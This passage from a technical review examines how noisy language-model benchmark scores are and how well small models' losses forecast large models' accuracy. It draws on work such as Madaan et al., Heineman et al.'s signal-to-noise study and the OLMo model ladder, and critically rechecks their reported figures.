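Seed noise here is the standard deviation across the ten models, averaged over the 21 stages of training. The intervals are averages over all 210 checkpoints. COPA, a test of cause and effect with only 100 questions, has the most seed noise.

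Madaan and colleagues note that seed noise is generally well below the 95% interval. This is partly because the interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, while seed noise is reported as one standard deviation, and partly because all ten models answered the same questions, so seed noise excludes the noise from the choice of questions. On HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge, COPA and HumanEval, seed noise is about half of one standard error.

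On MMLU in the letter format, by contrast, seed noise is 0.57 points, larger than the standard error of 0.37. If each question's mark varied independently, seed noise could not exceed the standard error, so changing the seed must have moved many answers together. A change in which letter a model prefers could do this if the correct answers aren't spread perfectly evenly over the letters. By the earlier formula for shared shifts, a correlation of only 0.0001 between questions would be enough to explain the gap.

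Wang also found differences between benchmarks when comparing pairs of training seeds. More pairs differed significantly than chance would produce on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, but fewer did on HellaSwag. Wang thanks Madaan for question-level data, so this may not be independent evidence.

Monotonicity on the same MMLU questions was 0.09 with answer letters and 0.95 with answer texts. The letter-format scores stayed at chance throughout the 210 billion tokens, so their order was mostly noise. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its letter-format score jumped at around 800 billion tokens and overtook its answer-text score. They recommend answer texts for small experiments, since scores in the two formats correlated at 0.92 among fully trained models.

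### Whether continuous scores are less noisy

Continuous scores rose more steadily than accuracy on most of the benchmarks Madaan and colleagues tested, most clearly on COPA. They claim in a caption that this held for every benchmark, but their table shows two exceptions. Monotonicity was 0.74 for accuracy and 0.30 for the continuous score on GSM8K, and 0.37 and 0.29 on AGIEval, a collection of human exam questions. AGIEval is weak evidence either way because its scores stayed near chance. GSM8K is a more serious exception because accuracy was slowly improving there.

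They also calculated a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the average score of the ten final models by the standard deviation of their scores. The ratio was higher for continuous scores on every benchmark where they compared the two. On ARC-Challenge, it rose from 46 to 382.

This ratio can be high for a test that measures nothing. The models were only guessing on MMLU in the letter format, but its ratio for accuracy is 52 because the formula counts the 25 points that a model gets by guessing as signal. HumanEval, where the models had made real progress, has a ratio of 7.

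Subtracting chance level before computing the ratio weakens the case for the continuous score, which varies very little between seeds but also rises very little above chance. The continuous scores for multiple choice appear to be shares of the probability among the options, so chance is 0.25 with four options. After the subtraction, the ratio on ARC-Challenge is 17 for accuracy and 26 for the continuous score, so the continuous score's advantage falls from eightfold to about one and a half times. On HellaSwag, accuracy has the higher ratio, at about 390 against 230.

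### Other training runs

Other experiments suggest that average scores over several benchmarks are more stable than scores on single ones. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training on three separate sets of data. CommonsenseQA scores ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%, but the average over ten tasks ranged only from 55.5% to 55.7%. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with different seeds and data orders. Their average scores were between 54.0% and 54.5%, but their scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, varied by 1.6 points.

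*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports less stable results. Eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens gave widely varying accuracies, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting parameters changed. Accuracy on HellaSwag was again relatively stable.

Loss varies little between runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the validation loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting parameters changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from five runs, which is too few to show which source matters more. For comparison, under the formula refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers loss by about 0.20.

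A standard deviation can mislead if most runs agree and a few go badly wrong. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) studied 50 training runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters and found that training was mostly consistent across seeds, with some outliers.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give an example from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. They trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, which also set the data order. Two runs scored 76.2% and 76.4%, but the third scored 68.7%. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than every effect of data or method they had been studying, and more than twice the ±3.4 points they expected from the finite number of questions.

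Much of the drop came from logic questions with the answers true, false and unknown. In one comparison, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model labelled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead. More questions can't average out this kind of shift, because it affects many answers in the same way. Three runs are too few to show how often this happens, and training a model from scratch may be less fragile.

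### Sampled answers on small reasoning tests

Many tests of reasoning have few questions. AIME, an American school mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested finished models on AIME repeatedly, changing the random seed that controls which tokens a model draws when it writes an answer. Differences in a model's score across these repeated tests therefore have nothing to do with training.

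Over ten runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 28.7% on the 2024 problems, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and 22.3% on the 2025 problems, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Other groups had trained this model further with reinforcement learning and reported improvements, but most of these were too small to distinguish from chance.

Wang's two kinds of noise explain why ten runs don't settle the matter. The formula for the standard error gives √(0.287 × 0.713/30), or 8.3 points, for the total noise in a single run on the 2024 problems. The sampling of answers contributes the observed 4.8 points. Since variances add, the choice of problems contributes

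√(8.3² − 4.8²) ≈ 6.8 points

Averaging ten runs reduces the 4.8 to about 1.5 but doesn't change the 6.8. The average is then a good estimate of the model's score on those 30 problems, but still a poor measure of the model's ability in competition mathematics.

Prompt format and other test settings also affect scores, but their effects aren't random noise, so repeating runs with the same settings can't remove them. Hochlehnert and colleagues got lower scores when they left out the question layout that a model was trained on. Moving to a different computing cluster changed AIME scores by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. A forecaster who collects published scores from many developers may therefore be comparing test settings as much as models.

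### Comparing the noise with the spread between models

A benchmark with little noise is still useless for choosing between models if they all score about the same. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, therefore replaced Madaan and colleagues' ratio with one that takes the gap between models into account:

noise = standard deviation of the score over a model's last few checkpoints / its mean score

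signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, for models trained with similar compute

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

For example, in one set of small models, CommonsenseQA and MMLU had almost the same signal, 0.056 and 0.054. Their noise was 0.01 and 0.004, so their signal-to-noise ratios were about 6 and 14. A test on which all the models score near chance gets a low ratio, because their scores are so similar.

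Checkpoint noise takes little extra compute to measure because developers save checkpoints anyway. To test whether it can substitute for seed noise, Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also had more noise from starting parameters (R² = 0.82) and data order (R² = 0.86), where R² is the share of variation in one measure explained by the other. Checkpoint noise can therefore help identify which benchmarks are noisy, but these results don't show that the amounts of noise are equal.

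They then tested whether the signal-to-noise ratio predicts decision accuracy, which is the share of pairs of training recipes that rank in the same order for small models as for large ones. Random guessing would give 50%. They used the 25 recipes from DataDecide, which make 300 pairs, and compared models of 60 to 750 million parameters with models of 1 billion. Across benchmarks, the ratio correlated with decision accuracy at R = 0.791. Signal alone and noise alone were only weakly related to it.

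The ratio also changes with model size. On SocialIQA, a test about everyday social situations, it fell from 8.7 for models with about 1.5 billion parameters to 2.0 at 32 billion, as the models' scores drew closer together. On Minerva MATH, a harder test, it rose from 2.3 to 10.2. So a benchmark that separates small models well may not separate large ones.

Heineman and colleagues used the two-step method to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tasks. Tasks with noisier scores over the model's last 30 checkpoints tended to have larger relative forecast errors (R = 0.653), consistent with the link between noise and error that Bhagia and colleagues had drawn in their ladder study.

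This correlation may overstate the effect of noise. Both measures divide by the model's score, so a low score makes both larger. Hard tasks such as programming may also have both noisy scores and curves that are difficult to extrapolate. Even without adjusting for these problems, the correlation accounts for only 43% of the variation in error between tasks.

### What the remedies achieve

Heineman and colleagues tried three ways of improving the ratio, one of which was to average a model's score over its last few checkpoints. Doing this for both small and large models raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. On most single benchmarks, decision accuracy changed by less than a point, and on a few it fell slightly. Averaging the small models' checkpoints reduced the forecast error on 20 of the 30 tasks. The error fell from 7.5% to 3.9% on GSM8K but rose from 7.7%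 to 8.9% on HumanEval. All these figures are for scores in bits per byte, which have less noise to remove than accuracy.

Another remedy was to drop noisy subtasks. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, even though it left fewer questions. Keeping six topics from AutoBencher, a set of questions that a language model generated, raised it by 5 points. However, the shortened MMLU test doesn't measure performance across all 57 subjects, which a developer may want to know.

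Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may indicate faulty questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But chance alone would put about seven there, so the evidence is weak.

Adding questions helped up to about 1,000 questions, but beyond that some benchmarks improved little. AutoBencher had over 30,000 questions but more checkpoint noise than a sample of 300 ARC-Easy questions. The formula for shared shifts predicts this if a model's answers shift together between checkpoints.

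The largest gains came from replacing accuracy with bits per byte on the correct answers. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result with the benchmark's usual score first, then the result with bits per byte. Decision accuracy is how well models with 150 million parameters predict the ranking of models at 1 billion, and forecast error is for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Relative forecast error (%) | Decision accuracy (%) |
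|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 → 44.8 | 9.7 → 2.1 | 83.3 → 95.0 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 → 14.9 | 1.4 → 1.0 | 74.3 → 95.3 |
| MMLU | 9.8 → 35.9 | 4.3 → 0.4 | 89.0 → 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 → 7.0 | 38.6 → 5.9 | 46.0 → 76.7 |
| PIQA | 4.2 → 8.8 | 0.5 → 1.3 | 73.3 → 72.7 |
| Jeopardy | 20.2 → 22.6 | 3.5 → 18.6 | 82.0 → 83.0 |
| SQuAD | 23.8 → 29.0 | 7.6 → 27.8 | 59.7 → 61.7 |

Measuring in bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks and forecast error on 73%. The gains were especially large on benchmarks like GSM8K, where small models can solve almost nothing. The exceptions include Jeopardy (quiz questions) and SQuAD (reading comprehension), where forecast errors were several times larger in bits per byte. The signal-to-noise ratio had risen slightly on both, so less noise is evidently not enough to make a curve easy to extrapolate.

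These comparisons also change the target of the forecast, from the large model's accuracy in the first figure of each pair to its bits per byte in the second. An error of 0.4% in bits per byte on MMLU doesn't mean the forecaster can predict accuracy that closely, since they still have to convert bits per byte into accuracy. Results were more mixed in DataDecide, which used small models' likelihood scores to predict how large models would rank by accuracy.

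### Item response theory

Designers of school exams have long used item response theory to get more information from fewer questions. The common version gives each test-taker an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty (b) has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The higher the question's discrimination (a), the more steeply that chance rises with ability. After estimating a and b for each question from the answers of many test-takers, an examiner can estimate a new test-taker's ability from a few well-chosen questions.

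Madaan and colleagues wrote of the "false promise" of item response theory for language models. They scored their ten models on 100-question versions of three benchmarks, using questions that an earlier project had selected with the theory. Compared with the full benchmarks, seed noise rose from 0.21 to 2.06 points on HellaSwag, from 0.80 to 1.80 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.41 to 1.16 on GSM8K. In a wider set of 70 models, up to 12% of pairs changed order.

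The small number of questions could explain all of this extra seed noise. HellaSwag has about 100 times as many questions as its short version, so if the questions vary independently, the short version should have about ten times the noise, 2.1 instead of 0.21. The same calculation gives 2.7 for ARC-Challenge and 1.5 for GSM8K, both above the figures Madaan and colleagues measured. Judging the theory requires comparing these short versions with other 100-question tests.

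Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, made that comparison by measuring how much scores moved up and down between checkpoints, relative to the total improvement over training. Across six benchmarks, the figure averaged 19.8 for 100 random questions and 30.5 for the fixed sets that Madaan and colleagues had criticised, which supports their criticism. When the software chose each question to suit the ability the model had shown so far, as in adaptive exams for people, the figure fell to 6.1. Using the theory only to score random questions gave 17.8, so most of the improvement came from the adaptive choice.

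In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) used the theory to make forecasts. They assume ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. To forecast a benchmark score, they put the large model's predicted ability into the formula for each question and average the results. Their best version uses the probability a model gives the correct choice instead of a mark of 0 or 1, which provides more information per question.

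They tested this on DataDecide, using five recipes to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination, then evaluating the other 20 recipes on 50 adaptively chosen questions per benchmark. On ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, the method's decision accuracy matched that of a standard two-step forecast of the correct choice's probability, and it was better on four other benchmarks. The method produced no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

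Truong and colleagues attribute these failures to questions that are too alike in difficulty and discrimination, and they describe the benchmarks as extremely noisy. That description doesn't seem to fit HellaSwag, which had the least seed noise in Madaan and colleagues' table. Heineman and colleagues also found little noise on HellaSwag in the DataDecide models, but they found little spread between recipes too, and that small spread seems a better explanation.

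The positive result doesn't refute the negative one, because the methods differ. Madaan and colleagues used fixed sets of questions and scored answers as right or wrong, while Truong and colleagues used adaptive sets and probabilities. The newer method also needs answers from earlier models to estimate each question's difficulty. The five recipes in the experiment appear to have supplied models up to the target size, but a forecaster planning the largest model yet would have no models of that size.

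### The smallest error a forecast can show

To check a forecast, a developer compares it with the large model's measured score, which is itself noisy. If the noise in that score has a standard deviation of σ and is independent of the forecast, then

average squared error = (forecast's true error)² + σ²

If the noise is normally distributed, even a perfect forecast of the underlying score will miss the measured score by about 0.8σ on average. Only luck can bring a particular forecast closer.

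Heineman and colleagues give four example benchmarks on which the forecast error was about 2% to 3%. The checkpoint noise in the 13-billion-parameter model's score was 5.6% on MBPP+, a set of programming problems, 1.2% on SocialIQA, 0.6% on MMLU and 0.2% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. On MBPP+, even a perfect forecast would typically miss a single checkpoint's score by about 4.5%, so an error of 2% to 3% doesn't prove that the forecasting method is good. On TriviaQA, an error of that size is at least ten times the noise, so it must come almost entirely from the forecast.

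Averaging the large model's last checkpoints gives a more reliable target, but seed noise remains because developers rarely train their largest model twice.

Noise in the small models does more damage, because extrapolation magnifies it. Suppose a forecaster draws a straight line through the scores of two models, the second trained with ten times the compute of the first, and extends it to a model with 100 times the compute of the second. The forecast is

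second score + 2 × (second score − first score) = 3 × second score − 2 × first score

If each score has independent noise of σ, the forecast has noise of √(9 + 4) × σ, or 3.6σ. With the checkpoint noise that Bhagia and colleagues measured in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this comes to 6.9 points on BoolQ and 1.3 on CommonsenseQA. A real ladder has more models, which reduces the error, but fitting a curve with more constants can increase it again.

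Some forecasts miss by far more than noise can explain. The forecast of GSM8K accuracy in the Delphi suite was 13 points too low, although van Adrichem and colleagues had sampled 64 answers per problem. With that many answers, sampling adds at most about 0.15 points of noise to the largest model's score. Seed noise on GSM8K was only 0.41 points in Madaan and colleagues' models, but those models scored much lower. More precise measurement would not have helped much, because the small models were on the flat part of the curve.

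## The view that loss on correct answers should be forecast first

When all the small models are on the flat part of an accuracy curve, forecasters have to extrapolate something other than accuracy, usually the loss on correct answers. A two-step forecast first uses a fitted loss formula to predict the large model's loss from its size, data or compute, then uses a fitted accuracy curve to convert that loss into accuracy.

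### The case for forecasting the loss

Loss on correct answers changes whenever the probability of the correct answer changes, even if accuracy stays at chance. Suppose the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.001 to 0.01 while a wrong option stays at 0.05. The model gets the question wrong both times, but the loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6. Loss can therefore show a trend across small models that all score at chance.

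Magnusson and colleagues saw the benefit in DataDecide on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The small models solved so few problems that ranking them by accuracy was little better than guessing which training dataset would produce the more accurate large model. When the researchers ranked the same small models by the average probability of a correct solution, about 80% of the predictions about the large models' accuracy were right.

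Another advantage of this loss is that it is measured on the task itself. Adding program code to the training data could make a model better at programming but slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, so its validation loss would rise while its loss on correct programs fell.

The loss on correct answers also leaves out the wrong options, and Schaeffer and colleagues attributed most of the weakening in the link between accuracy and compute to those options.

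The loss on correct answers is a loss on text, so the formula Hoffmann and colleagues used for validation loss may also apply to it. Bhagia and colleagues made this assumption and fitted the formula to their small models' losses on eight benchmarks. The average fitting error ranged from 0.2% to 1.2%.

These advantages matter only if loss also predicts accuracy, which can take work to achieve. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) tests how well models imitate people's answers and choices. The researchers adjusted their tasks and prompts so that loss would generally predict accuracy. An S-shaped curve then explained more than 40% of the variation in accuracy for 16 of 17 regions in one task, but for only 15 of 24 psychology experiments in another.

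### What the accuracy curve assumes

A simple model illustrates what a single curve from loss to accuracy assumes, although real benchmarks may not follow it. For each question, take the log-probability per byte of the correct answer and subtract that of the strongest wrong answer. The result is the margin. A question counts as correct when its margin is positive, so accuracy is the share of questions with positive margins. If the margins follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, then

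accuracy = Φ(m/s)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Accuracy is 50% when m/s is 0, 84% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 2.

The mean margin is the difference between two average losses. If L is the loss on correct answers and R is the average loss on the strongest wrong answers, then m = R − L and

accuracy = Φ((R − L)/s)

The following invented numbers show how models with the same loss on correct answers can have different accuracies:

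| | L | R | s | m/s | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 69% |
| More probable wrong answers | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 60% |
| Less spread between questions | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 84% |

A single accuracy curve therefore exists only if the average loss determines m/s. This may be roughly true for models of one design trained on the same data. As these models improve, the probabilities of the wrong options and the spread between questions may both change in a regular way. The fitted curve then includes the effect of the wrong options, so nobody has to measure it separately. The two-step forecast still depends on the wrong options, even though the loss formula leaves them out.

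Bhagia and colleagues found good evidence for a shared curve within one model family. On each of eight benchmarks, the losses and accuracies of small models of different sizes, and of their intermediate checkpoints, fell close to a single S-shaped curve. When they put the actual losses of two much larger models into these curves, the predicted accuracies had an average relative error of 3.7% for one model and 3.5% for the other. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* points out that forecasts from validation loss rest on a similar assumption, that the average loss is enough to predict accuracy.

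An average can also hide differences between questions that matter when a model gets several attempts at each one. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) treats the S-shaped curve from average loss to average accuracy as established, and considers using it to forecast the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The naive method, putting the average accuracy p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, can overestimate this chance. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its average accuracy is 50%, and the formula gives 75% for two attempts, but the true figure is still 50%.

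### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early forecast of a related quantity on HumanEval. For each problem, the pass rate is the share of a model's sampled programs that pass the tests. It estimates the total probability of every program that would pass, so its logarithm is similar to the log-probability of a correct answer. OpenAI found an approximate power law between the average logarithm and training compute C:

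−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

OpenAI fitted the constants α and k using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it recorded its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training.

Very low pass rates are hard to measure by sampling. If one program in 100,000 passes, a test with 1,000 samples will probably find none. OpenAI therefore restricted the method to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It showed the result for the third-easiest group and called that forecast very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. The report doesn't give the size of any of these errors.

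The average logarithm of the pass rate also doesn't determine the benchmark score. Two problems with pass rates of 50% each have almost the same average logarithm as two with pass rates of 90% and 28%, but the average pass rate is 50% in the first case and 59% in the second. The published forecasts would therefore need a further step to predict GPT-4's overall HumanEval score of 67%.

Meta forecast the ARC-Challenge accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, by first forecasting the model's loss on the correct answers. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations and found the best model size for each amount of compute. It then fitted a straight line relating compute to these models' loss on the correct answers, and an S-shaped curve relating loss to accuracy. The large model was trained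 with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,800 times as many as the largest run in the fit. Meta reports that the forecast was only slightly too low, but doesn't give the size of the error.

This was a long extrapolation in loss but a shorter one in accuracy, because Meta fitted the accuracy curve to its older Llama 2 models as well as the small models. The Llama 2 models had used more compute, so their performance was closer to what was expected of the large model. But they had a different tokenizer and training data mixture, so their losses may not have been fully comparable with those of the small models. Dividing the loss by the answer's length doesn't remove this problem, since even bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, as *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) explains.

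When Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the two-step method to the Delphi suite, the small models' accuracies were all close to zero, so the fit couldn't determine where the curve should rise. The curve fitted well once they assumed they had stronger models to supply the missing part. Extrapolating the loss therefore doesn't remove the need for some models with accuracy above the floor.

### The ladder of 16 models

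Meta showed its method on only one benchmark, while Bhagia and colleagues tested theirs on eight and published the error for each. Their targets were a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on about 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter one trained on 5 trillion. Training all 16 small models took 5.2 × 10²¹ operations, which is 3.2% of the compute used for the 7B model and 1.3% of that used for the 13B model. The largest small model used about a 200th of the 13B model's compute.

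They trained each of the four small sizes on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. This let them estimate the effects of model size N and data D separately, without first searching for the best model size at each compute budget. For MMLU, the fitted loss in bits per byte was 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45.

To reduce noise, they averaged each small model's loss over its last five checkpoints. This left 16 measurements for fitting five constants.

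The accuracy curve has the general form

accuracy(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the curve, k controls its steepness, and a and b set its upper and lower limits. For MMLU, the fitted curve was

accuracy(L) = 1.00 − 0.74 / (1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

At a very high loss this gives 26%, which is close to the chance level of 25%.

For this curve, Bhagia and colleagues used about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy from final and intermediate checkpoints. They discarded the first 10% of each run, where the scores were especially noisy, and replaced the remaining values with moving averages over five checkpoints. The pairs come from only 16 training runs, so they provide much less evidence than 1,400 independent measurements would.

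They also added an artificial point with a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 100%. This prevents a bad fit when the data are noisy and the small models score poorly. The point is reasonable in principle, because a loss of 0 would mean that every correct answer had a probability of 1, but it is far from any real measurement. The loss predicted by the formula for MMLU never falls below 0.45, however large the model. A good model's accuracy may also level off below 100% if the benchmark has faulty answer keys.

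When Magnusson and colleagues tried the two-step method on the DataDecide models, the anchor reduced the average absolute error only slightly, from 3.1 points to 2.8. Also discarding the first half of the checkpoints reduced it to 2.6 points. These forecasts extrapolated much less far, since the 1-billion-parameter targets had only 2.3 times the compute of the largest models used for fitting.

The MMLU forecast for the 7B model shows how the two curves work together. With N = 6.89 × 10⁹ and D = 3.95 × 10¹², the loss formula gives

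L = 0.208 + 0.095 + 0.45 = 0.753

and the accuracy curve gives

accuracy = 1.00 − 0.74 / (1 + e^(−4.83 × 0.133)) ≈ 51.5%

The measured accuracy was about 49%. The original forecast missed by only 0.6 points, and the miss here is probably larger because the published constants are rounded. For example, changing the first exponent from 0.23 to 0.225 lowers the result by about 2 points, to 49.6%.

### Where the ladder succeeded and failed

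The table gives the absolute errors in percentage points, first for the 7B model and then for the 13B model. Bhagia and colleagues tried forecasting accuracy from the loss on correct answers, from a loss that takes the wrong answers into account, and from the loss on C4, a collection of general web text.

| Benchmark | Questions | Loss on correct answers | Loss with wrong answers | Loss on general text |
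|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 9.0 / 10.4 | 1.1 / 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 / 2.1 | 5.9 / 8.7 | 3.7 / 4.7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 / 0.9 | 2.5 / 2.4 | 0.6 / 1.2 |
| SocialIQA | 1,954 | 1.2 / 1.6 | 0.5 / 0.8 | 3.7 / 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 / 3.5 | 1.9 / 2.0 | 4.2 / 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 / 3.8 | 3.5 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 / 9.9 | 4.5 / 5.4 | 1.0 / 1.7 |
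| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 / 11.1 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 0.9 / 2.5 |
| Average of the eight | | 3.8 / 4.2 | 5.1 / 5.3 | 2.0 / 3.5 |

Forecasts that used the loss on correct answers were within about 2 points on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and SocialIQA. The two targets aren't independent tests, because they shared a data mixture and their forecasts came from the same fitted curves. This helps explain why the two errors on each benchmark are so similar.

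ARC-Challenge was the worst failure. The forecast for the 7B model was about 51%, but the model scored about 61.5%, a relative error of 16.9%. For the 13B model the relative error was 17.5%. The loss formula was

L(N, D) = 702,975/N^0.79 + 38.45/D^0.20 + 0.65

Because the exponent on N is large, the benefit of increasing model size shrinks quickly. The size term contributes 0.20 to the loss at 190 million parameters, 0.045 at 1.3 billion and only 0.012 at 7 billion. The formula gives a loss of about 0.78 for the 7B model, but the actual loss was about 0.73. The accuracy curve made the accuracy forecast worse, because it gave too low an accuracy even for the actual loss.

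A simpler formula predicts loss from compute alone and has three constants instead of five. Its error for the 7B model's loss on ARC-Challenge was 2.4%, compared with 7.0% for the five-constant formula, so the five-constant formula may have overfitted the 16 measurements. On MMLU, however, the simpler formula had the larger error, 4.3% compared with 1.3%, perhaps because it doesn't account for how compute is split between model size and data.

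A poor forecast of loss doesn't always lead to a poor forecast of accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the loss formula was wrong by 11.7% for the 7B model, but the relative error in accuracy was only 4.2%, because accuracy changes slowly with loss on that benchmark. Even where the curve is steepest, a change of 0.01 in loss changes accuracy by about 0.5 points, compared with 0.9 on MMLU and 2.3 on HellaSwag. The loss formula has to be especially accurate on a benchmark like HellaSwag, where it was wrong by only 0.3%.

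Bhagia and colleagues looked for a way to identify in advance which benchmarks would be difficult to forecast. They compared how much the loss of a 1.3-billion-parameter model fluctuated between checkpoints with the accuracy curve's error on the 7-billion-parameter target model. The correlation was 0.821 across ten benchmarks, including BoolQ and WinoGrande, which they had left out of the main forecasts because of noise.

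This result depends heavily on WinoGrande, which had both the noisiest loss and by far the largest error, at 23.7%. Across the other nine benchmarks, the correlation falls to about 0.33. The 0.821 correlation is also only with the accuracy curve's error when the curve uses the target's actual loss. The correlation with the complete forecast's error is about 0.32 across all ten benchmarks. On BoolQ, for instance, the loss formula was wrong by 11.4% and the accuracy curve by 4.3%, but the errors partly cancelled and the complete forecast was wrong by only 1.8%. Checkpoint noise may be a useful warning, but there is little evidence from these ten benchmarks that it reliably predicts the size of the final error.

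The size of the ladder had a clearer effect on MMLU, where reducing the ladder's compute from 3.2% to 0.1% of the 7B target's raised the relative error from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder generally helped more than training the small ones for longer. The researchers also used the full ladder to forecast a 32-billion-parameter model with about 220 times the ladder's total compute. The errors were larger overall, but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and SocialIQA.

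All these results are for the answer-text format. In the letter format, accuracy started at chance, jumped at about the same point in training on every benchmark, and then rose steadily. A single S-shaped curve couldn't fit this pattern. To forecast MMLU in this format, Bhagia and colleagues had to fit the accuracy curve to checkpoints of the target models, taken after the jump. The errors were only 0.3 and 0.4 points, but the method needed about half of the 7B model's training run and a quarter of the 13B model's. Because the run must already be under way, the method could only help a developer decide whether to finish it.

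### Including the wrong answers in the loss

Accuracy depends on the wrong answers, so a loss that includes them might be expected to give better forecasts. For each question, Bhagia and colleagues calculated

loss with wrong answers = −ln( e^(−L_correct) / sum of e^(−L) over all the options )

Here L is each option's loss per byte. The result is low when the correct answer has a much lower loss than the others.

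When the researchers converted the targets' actual losses to accuracy, this measure gave an average relative error of 2.75%, compared with 3.6% for the loss on correct answers. But it was harder to extrapolate: on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the forecasts of the loss were wrong by 4% to 5%, and these errors had a large effect on the predicted accuracy.

The effect was large because this loss has a very narrow range, so clear differences in accuracy correspond to tiny differences in the loss. On PIQA, which offers two ways of doing an everyday physical task, random guessing corresponds to a loss of 0.69, and 83% accuracy corresponds to a loss of 0.65. Suppose the correct answer has a loss of 0.85 per byte and the wrong one 0.95. The model chooses the correct answer, but that answer's share in the formula is only 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)), or 52.5%, which gives a loss of 0.64. For the 13B model, an error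 of 0.6% in the loss on PIQA led to an error of 2.9% in accuracy.

The loss that includes wrong answers gave larger errors on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge, and smaller ones on the other four benchmarks. Bhagia and colleagues prefer the loss on correct answers because they give most weight to MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions. This choice is reasonable, but it rests mainly on two benchmarks. The results also don't show that any loss without wrong answers will be better, since a measure with a wider range might be easier to use.

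The loss on general text had the lowest average error of the three, which counts against the argument that forecasts should use a loss specific to the task. Most of its advantage comes from the two ARC benchmarks. On the other six, the loss on correct answers gave an average error of 2.0 points for each target, while the loss on general text gave 2.4 and 3.9 points. Bhagia and colleagues suggest that C4 may contain text similar to some of the benchmarks, and expect a loss specific to the task to be safer for new benchmarks. Choosing the best loss for each benchmark would give even smaller errors, but a forecaster would have to choose before seeing the large model's scores.

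### Using the proxy to choose training data

A developer comparing collections of training text may only need to know which will produce the better model. The simplest method is to train one small model on each collection and assume their ranking will hold for larger models. Magnusson and colleagues found that ranking models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the order of about 80% of pairs at 1 billion parameters. Each small model took about 2% of the compute of a large one.

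They compared this ranking with eight forecasts from fitted curves, six of which predicted loss first. None of the eight led to better decisions than the ranking for the same compute. In principle, a fitted curve has an advantage because it can predict that one collection will overtake another as models grow. But a forecast that is 3 points off can lead to the wrong choice if the true difference is 1 point. A method that forecasts accuracy fairly well may therefore not help in choosing between similar collections.

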